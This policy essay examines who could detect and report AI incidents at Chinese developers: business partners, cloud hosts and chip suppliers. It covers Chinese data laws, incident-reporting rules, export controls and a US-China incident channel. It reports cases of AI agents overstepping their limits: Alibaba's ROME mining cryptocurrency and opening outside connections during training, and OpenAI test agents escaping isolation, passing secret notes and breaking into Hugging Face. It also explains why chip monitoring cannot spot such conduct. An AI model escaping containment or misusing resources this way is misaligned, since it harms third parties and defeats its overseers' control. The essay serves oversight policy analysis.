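The most direct obstacle to a warning is Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the approval of the Chinese authorities. A company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million and the loss of its business licence if the consequences are serious. The staff responsible can also be fined.

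The article has gaps. It opens with requests from foreign authorities, so a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover unrequested warnings, though the ban itself has no such limit. It applies to data stored in China, so it wouldn't cover logs that a foreign company keeps on servers in Singapore. The law also doesn't define a law enforcement body. The US Commerce Department office that investigates export control breaches surely is one, but an embassy or a government institute that tests AI models probably isn't. Fonterra's conversations with a New Zealand diplomat therefore probably would not have violated Article 36, at least if nobody handed over Sanlu's files.

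Other laws might still cover them. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since 1 July 2023, extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to any documents, data, materials or items "related to national security and interests", a phrase it does not define. A company cannot know beforehand whether a leading AI developer's training logs fall under it, but they are more likely to if Beijing values the developer highly. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, forbids sending classified information abroad and protects the unclassified "work secrets" of government bodies.

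Foreign companies were already worried about this before the revised law took effect. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates potential business partners for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees. In April police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of the American consultancy Bain. In May state television showed searches at several offices of Capvision, a consultancy that connects investors with industry experts, and accused it of helping foreign clients obtain sensitive information.

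None of the three companies had warned anybody about an accident, so the raids are indirect evidence of what would happen to a company that did. The only penalty announced for Mintz was a fine of about $1.5 million from Beijing's statistics bureau for carrying out surveys without approval. But its five detained employees were not released until March 2025, two years after the raid. The people at a foreign company who would notice an incident at a Chinese partner are mostly its local staff, who are also the easiest to detain. New Zealand's government could ask Beijing not to arrest Fonterra's directors, but it is harder for a foreign government to plead for Chinese citizens.

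The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law instead concerns what a foreign government does with the information. It bars anyone from carrying out, or helping to carry out, a foreign country's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations, and lets those harmed sue in a Chinese court. If a chip company told the Commerce Department about an accident at a Chinese developer, and the department then put the developer on the Entity List, the developer could claim that the chip company had helped to sanction it. A court might well reject the claim, since reporting an accident is not the same as enforcing a sanction, but the company would still have to defend itself in China. In March 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, added detailed regulations for applying the law.

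China also amended its Cybersecurity Law, raising the maximum fines and widening the law's reach over people outside China from 1 January 2026. Abroad, the law used to cover those who attacked critical infrastructure, and it now covers those who endanger Chinese network security more generally. A foreign researcher who probed a Chinese developer's systems to confirm a rumour would therefore face more legal risk than a company that only passed on what it had seen in the normal course of business.

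These laws all restrict sending information abroad, but none stops a foreign partner from warning a ministry in Beijing, and the Log4j case suggests that the government wants to be told first. Fonterra could have done so in August 2008 but apparently didn't. Warning a ministry is now the safest option for a company and its staff, but the public would hear about the incident only if the government chose to announce it.

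### Whom a Chinese developer must tell

Several sets of rules oblige Chinese AI developers to report trouble. None was written solely for accidents involving AI systems.

| Rule | In force since | What must be reported | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on software flaws | September 2021 | Flaws in the company's own products | Industry ministry | 2 days |
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Illegal content, or illegal use by customers | The relevant authority | No fixed deadline |
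| Network data regulation | January 2025 | Flaws that endanger national security or the public interest | The relevant authority | 24 hours |
| Cybersecurity incident measures | November 2025 | Incidents above a set level of harm | For most companies, the provincial internet regulator | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

The generative AI measures cover few of the AI incidents that matter here. They require a provider whose model produces illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report the matter. But they apply only to services offered to the public in China, and they expressly exclude research and development. They therefore don't cover an agent that misbehaves during training, as ROME did at Alibaba.

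The incident measures are broader. According to Mondaq's *China's new cyber incident reporting rules*, they cover anyone who builds or operates a network in China or provides services through one, which would include an AI developer. An incident is an event that harms a network, an information system, or its data and applications, and the cause can be an attack, human error or a software malfunction. If an AI agent broke into someone's servers, the break-in would qualify whether or not anyone had told the agent to do it.

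But the duty applies only when an incident does enough harm, for example by causing direct losses of 5 million yuan or leaking the personal data of a million people. ROME's cryptocurrency mining almost certainly fell short of that, and from what outsiders know, the Tencent agents' attempts to get information out of Amap did too. Other developers could learn most from near misses like these, but a Chinese developer can usually keep them to itself without breaking the incident measures.

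Above that level the rules are strict, and they go some way towards fixing what went wrong in Shijiazhuang, where the city government held Sanlu's letter for 38 days in 2008. Most companies now report to the province rather than the city, and the province has one hour to report a major incident to the national regulator. A company that hides an incident faces a heavier penalty, and one that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may get a lighter penalty or none. These rules depend on the company recognising the incident, which Alibaba's researchers at first failed to do with ROME.

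An operator must require, by contract or otherwise, the firms that maintain its systems or look after their security to tell it promptly about incidents they detect and to help it report them. A foreign supplier with such a contract would have a clear duty to warn its Chinese customer, but no duty to warn anyone else.

Developers report incidents to the authorities, not the public, with a partial exception for people whom an incident harms. The network data regulation requires companies to notify those people, and the rule on software flaws requires providers to warn affected users. A foreign partner should therefore hear about a leak if it was also a customer and its own data had leaked, but a partner that was only a shareholder would have no claim to be notified.

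The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, included serious incident reporting among the indicators in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. It graded seven companies, and the two Chinese ones, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, both received an F overall. The institute cautioned that the index rewards voluntary self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates AI. The grades are poor evidence of how much either company tells its regulator, since an outsider would not see those reports.

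### Who abroad would receive a warning

In 2008 Fonterra knew whom to approach, because New Zealand had an embassy in Beijing and a strong interest in dairy exports. A company with news of an AI incident would have more options but less guidance on which to choose. In the United States it could go to the FBI, the State Department, the agency that defends civilian networks, or the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. In Britain the AI Security Institute would be a natural place to start. These bodies know a good deal about AI, but none has an obvious duty to act on an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

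A government that receives the warning must then decide whether to tell Beijing, and the United States and China have been building a channel for that. They began high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. When officials met again in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to participants quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The idea of an emergency channel came back in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, had alarmed both governments.

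On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the channel the next day in nearly the same words, but used "AI" instead of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

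Neither announcement defined an incident. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary, people close to the Chinese negotiators said that there had been very little time in September and that the two sides would discuss specific problems in November. The commentary itself said the two sides had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what to do about a side that fails to report.

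On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described the channel as a direct one for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but nobody explained what these would be or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

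Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military operation that uses AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of the written statements from the talks mention this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments scheduled the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, United Daily News reported. Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri urged them in Caixin to move on to what developers must do before they release a system. In late November, the two governments had agreed to set up the channel but had not publicly defined its purpose.

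Even a working channel would depend on what each government knows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on when to notify each other. China's four-hour rule is part of such a system. The United States has no comprehensive federal equivalent, though California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office since January 2026.

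Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A Chinese agent that broke into an American hospital's systems would fit both descriptions, but the Americans would probably notice that without a hotline, so the hotline's main use would be to reassure them that nobody had ordered the attack. An accident confined to a Chinese laboratory would probably fit neither description, and only an insider or a business partner could reveal it. The 1986 nuclear convention has the same limitation, since it covers only accidents that could matter to another country.

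A hotline between Washington and Beijing could still help if a foreign partner had already warned Washington. In 2008 New Zealand spent 26 days working out what it knew and whom to call. An American official with a named counterpart in Beijing could be quicker, but a hotline would not have shortened most of New Zealand's delay, which came before anyone tried to telephone Beijing.

The channel could also make exposure less likely. Triolo said its durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A government that wants China to keep using the line has a reason to keep what it hears there confidential, and to keep quiet about any company warning it has passed on. Framatome's memo became news because somebody leaked it after it had circulated among several American departments. Officials with a confidential line to protect would probably show such a memo to fewer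 people.

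## What cloud and hosting companies could see and report

A hotline between Washington and Beijing is of little use unless somebody has something to report, and a cloud host might. Foreign companies host Chinese AI in three ways. Microsoft and Amazon put their names on cloud services inside China, data centres in Japan and Southeast Asia rent computers to Chinese developers, and companies anywhere can run models that Chinese developers have released for download.

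### What a host can observe

A host can see a customer's use of computing, its network traffic and its security alerts, and it knows the name of whoever pays the bill. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic but not the outside addresses the machines contact.

The host usually cannot see what a model does on rented machines. Large customers often rent whole servers that only they can log in to. They can also encrypt what they store, and some recent processors keep data encrypted even while computing with it. If an agent cheated on a test or deleted its operators' files without contacting anything outside the customer's machines, the host would see no sign of it.

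Billing records may not help a host detect an incident either. When ROME, the Alibaba agent, mined cryptocurrency during training, it used processors that its team already had, so a host that charged by the machine would have billed the usual amount.

| What there is to see | Foreign-branded cloud inside China | Data centre abroad with a Chinese customer | Foreign company running a released Chinese model |
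|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machines | The Chinese operator | The foreign host | The foreign host |
| Customer's name | The operator knows it | The host knows it, unless a middleman signed the contract | The host knows its own users |
| Amount of computing | The operator knows it | The host knows it | The host knows it |
| Traffic records and security alerts | The operator holds them | The host holds them | The host holds them |
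| What the model does in use | Normally only the customer knows | Normally only the customer knows | The host may know, if it keeps questions and answers |
| An accident in training | Visible if it sets off an alert at the operator | Visible if it sets off an alert at the host | Not visible |

### Foreign brands inside China

Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud services in China through local partners, and the services are broadly similar to those they sell elsewhere, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. The Chinese company 21Vianet operates Microsoft's cloud there, and Sinnet and NWCD operate Amazon's.

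Customers contract with the Chinese operator, whose staff run the data centres and hold the account records, traffic logs and security alerts. Microsoft and Amazon supply the technology. Their engineers might learn of something odd if the operator asked for help with a difficult fault, but otherwise they depend on what the operator tells them. Fonterra was in roughly the same position with Sanlu, except that it also had seats on Sanlu's board.

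The operator is also a Chinese company that stores its logs in China, so Chinese rules on reporting incidents and sending data abroad apply to it. Its American partner could ask about a strange alert, but the operator would have good reasons not to answer.

These clouds are also an unlikely place for a major AI incident. US rules bar the export of the most advanced chips to China, regardless of whose brand a data centre carries. Chinese developers that wanted the best American chips generally had to look for them abroad. VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI* also reported, citing the research firm IDC, that Amazon was only the sixth-largest cloud provider in China in 2024.

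### Chinese developers renting abroad

American export controls created much of this business. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the chips, but they appeared able to rent time on them in a neighbouring country.

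In December 2025, newspapers reported that Tencent was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it was not allowed to buy, through a Japanese cloud provider called Datasection. The arrangement was legal at the time, according to the OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips*, a page of collected press coverage. One report described a US$1.2 billion deal for about 15,000 chips.

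Like Tencent, other Chinese companies have reportedly used computing power abroad. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech reportedly rented about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia, in a deal worth around $100 million. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly trained their Qwen and Doubao models in Southeast Asian data centres. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* relays both claims from other news outlets.

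Of the three kinds of host, those that own the machines and keep the logs outside China have the best combination of access and freedom to speak. China's ban on giving foreign authorities data stored in China does not apply to those logs, so Datasection, for example, could contact a ministry in Tokyo without Chinese approval.

But they have little to gain by speaking. The Indonesian operator bought its chips only after finding its Chinese customer. A host that has built a data centre around one customer could lose most of its income by reporting that customer to a government, and other Chinese companies would probably avoid it afterwards. Losing Tencent might put a small data centre company out of business, a risk Fonterra did not face with Sanlu.

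Nvidia may have reduced this dependence for its own reasons. In November 2026 it indicated that it would no longer sell chips to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A host with many other customers would risk less of its business by upsetting one.

### Middlemen

A host may also not know who its customer is. In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents, in which Chinese public bodies describe what they want to buy, and found that at least 11 organisations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon's cloud as their provider, and all four reached it through Chinese intermediaries.

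Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon account with access to Nvidia chips that the United States had barred from export to China. It bought the account through a company called Yunda Technology. Sichuan University bought access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud through another local firm. In such cases, the American host may see only the intermediary's name on the account. If the host noticed something alarming, it would warn the intermediary, which might not tell the university.

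Middlemen may be able to hide large customers as well as small ones. In one of the tenders, a research institute of the University of Science and Technology of China asked for 500 servers with eight advanced Nvidia chips each, or 4,000 chips in all. A company in Hefei fulfilled the order, and Reuters could not find out whose cloud it used. Two months after the tender, the United States put the university on the Entity List. If the cloud was foreign, its owner may have been serving a listed organisation without knowing it.

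None of this broke US rules as officials explained them at the time, because the rules controlled shipping chips but not renting them. The Commerce Department has since told hosting companies and their suppliers to find out who is behind an intermediary.

### Running a released Chinese model

Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download and run. A foreign company that runs one of these models controls the machines completely and may see every prompt and response.

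In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, and its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but the safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, on Hugging Face's own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this kept all of the attacker's data inside the company.

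That also means Zhipu received nothing. If GLM-5.2 had invented evidence or damaged files during the investigation, Hugging Face would have known first, and Zhipu would have found out only if Hugging Face told it. The foreign company would have had better information than the Chinese one, which is unusual.

A foreign company running a released model also has little to fear from publishing a fault, because it needs no contract with the developer and its records are outside China. But it may have trouble showing that the developer is to blame, because it may have altered the model or connected it to faulty tools. If it offers the model to its own customers, it may also lack evidence because it doesn't keep their conversations.

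This kind of host does little to expose hidden incidents, because anyone else with the model could find the same faults, and any training accident would have happened months earlier on the developer's machines.

### Who noticed ROME, and who disclosed it

In the ROME case, the first sign came from the cloud's firewall, not from the measurements that researchers watch during training. The researchers disclosed the incident themselves around December 2025, in a few paragraphs of a long technical paper, *Let It Flow*. The account appears in a section on how the team assembled its training data. It gives no date for the alerts and mentions no report to a regulator. The team used the episode to build examples of safe behaviour for later training, and the paper calls for "sustained community attention" to the problem.

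That attention was slow to arrive. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) appeared on 7 March, more than two months after the paper. Until then, hardly anyone outside the field had noticed the incident, though Alibaba's researchers had described it publicly and in English.

The case is somewhat encouraging because the researchers wrote about the incident voluntarily. But they had an incentive that a foreign host would lack. They could present the incident as a problem they had found and begun to solve, which is respectable in a research paper. A host that published the same alerts would have been accusing its customer of something the host did not understand.

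### How the Hugging Face break-in became known

The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. No Chinese company was responsible, but the case is useful because Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew it had caused it.

While OpenAI was testing its models, agents escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dates the break-in to 9 July, while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* dates it to 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, disclosed it publicly on 16 July, and also reported it to law enforcement. It could tell that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but not which model the agent used or who was running it.

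According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI had been affected. On 19 July OpenAI's staff identified an attack on its internal systems and linked it to the tests. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials they had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

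On 21 July, about ten days after the intrusion, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that this was five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

Hugging Face had several advantages over a typical foreign partner. It had detailed records because the agents had been inside its own systems. It had no need to protect whoever was behind the attack, and it had to warn its users, whom it advised to replace their access tokens. A cloud host has none of these advantages when its own paying customer is causing the trouble.

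If the agents had belonged to a Chinese developer, Hugging Face could have published the same disclosure on 16 July, and the public would have known that an AI agent had attacked an American company. But the public might not have learned whose agent it was. OpenAI identified itself after comparing findings with Hugging Face. A Chinese developer that discovered the same thing might have had to tell its provincial regulator, depending on the damage, but it would not have had to tell Hugging Face.

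Investigators can often trace an attack to a data centre, and the host that owns it knows who was renting the machines. A host in Japan could answer questions from the Japanese police, but a host in China would need official approval before answering foreign police. A victim and a host could therefore together expose an incident that neither could expose alone, without the host having to volunteer anything.

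The developer in this case was also slow for an innocent reason: it did not know. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said laboratories and government evaluators need to be able to contain such agents, monitor them and tell the parties they affect. "None exist today," she said in Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026).

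### American rules on knowing the customer

The US government has tried several times to control who rents advanced chips. Its measures would help a host find out whose machines an incident happened on, but none of them seems to require the host to report the incident.

| Measure | What it does | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | US cloud companies would verify users who train large AI models, and report training of models that could help cyberattacks | Not final by August 2024; does not appear to have taken effect since |
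| Remote Access Security Act | Would let the Commerce Department control remote use of chips as it controls exports | Passed the House 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026; not passed by the Senate as of mid-November |
| Commerce Department step on subsidiaries, May 2026 | Stops Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries from acquiring advanced chips without a licence | In force |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access, November 2026 | Requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |

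The 2024 proposal would have been the most useful for exposing incidents, because hosts would have told the government about certain training runs while they were happening. An official who later heard rumours of an accident would at least have known whom to ask.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the department legal authority over cloud services, which it had not treated as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

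The May 2026 step closed a gap that had let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries obtain Nvidia and AMD chips, according to the OECD's *US Closes Loophole Allowing Chinese Firms Overseas to Access Advanced AI Chips*. It may also have made those subsidiaries easier to observe. No host can watch a subsidiary that owns its machines, but a company that can no longer buy chips has to rent computing from an outside host.

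Six months later the department restricted renting too. Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to firms headquartered in China. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Tencent's reported 15,000 chips would far exceed the limit, while Shenzhen University's $28,000 account would be far below it. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see.

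The rule also covers computing that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary, and BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre refuses to share this information, the Commerce Department will presume that the supplier knows about a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Large hosts therefore have a strong reason to find out who their customers are.

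Cloud and hosting companies have to ask about ownership and quantity, not about what the customer's models do. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, BIS's own summary of the rule, lists no duty to report accidents. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so it could make incident reporting a condition of a licence. That would be a fairly easy way to get warnings from hosts, though they would still see only what crossed their networks.

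Without such a condition, the rule may discourage hosts from reporting accidents. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that BIS considers renting advanced chips to Chinese companies to have been illegal since 2023. A host that reported an accident to Washington in 2025 would therefore be admitting that it had served the customer. Framatome described a fault in order to get permission to help, but a host that described an accident at its customer would be more likely to have its licence refused.

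The department's legal position is open to challenge. It had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming it needed new powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A court might decide that the department still needs those powers.

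Host countries are also starting to collect their own information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The government could tell from these figures where large amounts of computing are, but not whether anything had gone wrong.

### Would stricter rules push training back into China?

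If renting computing power abroad becomes harder, Chinese developers may train more of their models at home. A foreign host would see nothing of that training, and the alerts would go to a Chinese cloud company that answers to Chinese regulators.

Some evidence suggests that developers move their work in response to rules. The boom in Southeast Asian data centres followed the restrictions on selling chips to China, so another restriction could plausibly move the work again. Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, planned to buy Amazon's services in 2024 because it could not get enough computing power from Alibaba, although it later said it had not made the purchase. This suggests that at least some Chinese users go abroad because domestic clouds are short of capacity, and would stay if those clouds had enough.

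Computing capacity inside China may also be growing. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip, an older but still powerful model, to approved customers in China. According to ServerNews, Beijing asked companies to hold off ordering while it decided how many Chinese chips they would have to buy alongside the H200s. The H200 would let developers do more training in China, and Beijing clearly wants them to use Chinese chips for it too.

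But moving home is costly. Telepolis reports that even the best Chinese chips have less computing power than Nvidia's and use more electricity, and that Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia's. Some companies would probably apply for licences, rent below the limit or look for hosts willing to break the rule. Others might train less.

The objection is probably right that something would be lost, but the loss would be smaller than it implies. No foreign host is publicly known to have reported an accident at a Chinese developer. ROME, the best-documented Chinese incident, happened on a Chinese cloud, and the public learned of it from Chinese researchers. Foreign hosting mainly makes it possible to ask the host for its records after somebody else has reported an accident, and that would no longer be possible if the machines were in China.

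It is too early to measure the effect of the November rule. Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The deadline is 17 February 2027, and many of their customers do not need to move before then.

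## What chip suppliers could see and report

A Chinese developer that trains its models in China has no foreign host, but it may still use foreign chips, mostly from the American company Nvidia or its smaller rival AMD. At Taishan, the equipment supplier Framatome seems to have known more about the damaged fuel than EDF, which owned part of the plant. Nvidia might likewise know more than a shareholder in the Chinese developer.

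The Taishan case is mostly a poor guide to what chip suppliers could see. Framatome serviced the reactor and knew the level of gas in the cooling water, which is a direct sign of damaged fuel. Nvidia's chips can run for years without its help, and what it can measure has little to do with how a model behaves.

### What a chip seller knows about its customers

| What the supplier has | What it can learn | What it cannot learn |
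|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Who bought the chips, and how many | Who is using them now |
| Driver and firmware updates | Which versions customers download | What the chips are computing |
| Returned chips | The serial number and the hardware fault | What the model was doing when the chip failed |
| Monitoring software, if the customer installs it | Temperature, power use, load, errors and sometimes location | What the model was asked and what it answered |
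| Support engineers | Whatever the customer shows them | Everything else |

Most of the public evidence is about Nvidia, but AMD sells the same kind of product and probably has the same limits.

Even Nvidia's sales records may not show which Chinese customers end up with its chips. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer for its article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers usually use a shell company in Malaysia or another third country. The company imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

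### Did Nvidia's engineers help train DeepSeek's model?

A chip supplier is most likely to learn about an incident through its support engineers, because a customer whose training run keeps failing may show them the run. In January 2026 a US congressman claimed that Nvidia's engineers had worked very closely with DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek make large gains in training efficiency through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). He cited records that Nvidia had given the committee. He also quoted an internal Nvidia report that DeepSeek's V3 model had needed only 2.788 million hours of chip time on the H800, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese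 market.

Nvidia replied that it would make no sense for China's military to depend on American technology. The reply did not address the letter's specific claims, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be nonsensical*.

The two quotations do not establish how much Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek. Both phrases appear almost word for word in DeepSeek's own technical report on V3, published in December 2024, where DeepSeek uses "co-design" to describe its own work. Nvidia's staff may have been quoting that public paper. They may well have helped DeepSeek too, and the committee has records that outsiders cannot check.

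Moolenaar himself wrote that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as a legitimate partner deserving "standard technical support". Even if the support went much further, it was aimed at speed. Engineers trying to improve a chip's performance need to know how long each step takes and how the developer has divided the work among the machines, but they have little reason to read the model's output.

The letter may also have made future warnings less likely. Moolenaar used Nvidia's records of its dealings with a customer to argue for tighter export controls. That gives chip companies a reason to write down less about their Chinese customers, and perhaps to ask them fewer questions.

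### A misbehaving agent, seen from the chip

Suppose a Chinese developer is training an agent on 1,000 Nvidia chips. The agent attempts tasks, and the developer's software adjusts the model based on how well the agent did. In one attempt, the agent writes a command to test a program, as instructed. In another, it writes a command to open a connection to a machine outside the company, as Alibaba's agent ROME did. Both commands are 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

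To write one token, a model does roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter it uses. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.) If this model uses 30 billion parameters, each command takes

2 × 30 billion × 500 = 30 trillion operations.

The sum is the same whatever the command does. Nvidia's H100 chip can do nearly 1,000 trillion such operations a second at its peak. At that speed, either command would take one chip about three hundredths of a second.

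The difference between the two commands appears only when they run, normally on an ordinary processor. By the time the forbidden connection goes out through the network equipment, where a firewall may catch it, the AI chip is generating tokens again.

Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, would not help much. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists everything the software collects. The software records each chip's temperature, power use, memory use and errors, how busy the chip is, and how much data it exchanges with other chips, along with serial numbers and the machine's own internet address. It does not record prompts, answers or the outside addresses the machine contacts, so the readings for the two commands would look alike.

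Cryptocurrency mining is a partial exception. Training a model relies heavily on tensor cores, the parts of a chip that multiply large grids of numbers, whereas mining mostly uses simpler whole-number arithmetic. Fleet Intelligence measures how busy each of these parts is. If an agent took over some chips to mine, as ROME did, the tensor cores on those chips might fall idle while the whole-number circuits stayed busy. Somebody looking for this pattern could find it but, like Alibaba's own team, would probably not suspect the model first.

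They would also need access to the readings. Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers install and manage themselves. The readings go to an online portal that Nvidia hosts, but the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

### Chips that report where they are

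American lawmakers have wanted chip companies to monitor something else, namely whether the chips have ended up in China.

One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within two milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, so it could be in southern Malaysia but not in China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not reply in less than 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves less, because the delay may come from the network rather than the distance.

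The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to write rules under which every advanced AI chip sold abroad came with some way of tracking its location or keeping count of it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A House committee passed a version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. However, ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require companies to build in tracking technology or a remote off switch, and let them count security practices they already had.

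The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but its chances looked good because congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the bill with lawmakers without endorsing it.

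Nvidia had earlier belonged to an industry group that called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November it announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. At the time, the software covered more than 100,000 chips, a small share of what Nvidia sells and roughly a sixth of the number of H200 chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong to enter mainland China.

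If an attack came from a data centre in Malaysia, location records could help show which chips were there and whether somebody had moved them without permission. But as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, the records would not show who was using the chips, because a customer can rent them from another country. An investigator would still have to ask the host for that information.

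The bill would also require chip companies to tell the Commerce Department about suspected diversion of chips to forbidden users, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. So this duty would not cover an AI accident on chips that had not been diverted.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a separate bill, has the same gap. It passed the Senate in May 2026 and would reward people who report illegal chip exports with 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An engineer who learned of both smuggled chips and a dangerous accident at a Chinese laboratory could be paid only for reporting the chips.

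### The H20 dispute

Beijing was suspicious of chip monitoring well before any law required it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk of "backdoors", or hidden ways into a device, in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia could already track its chips and switch them off remotely. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

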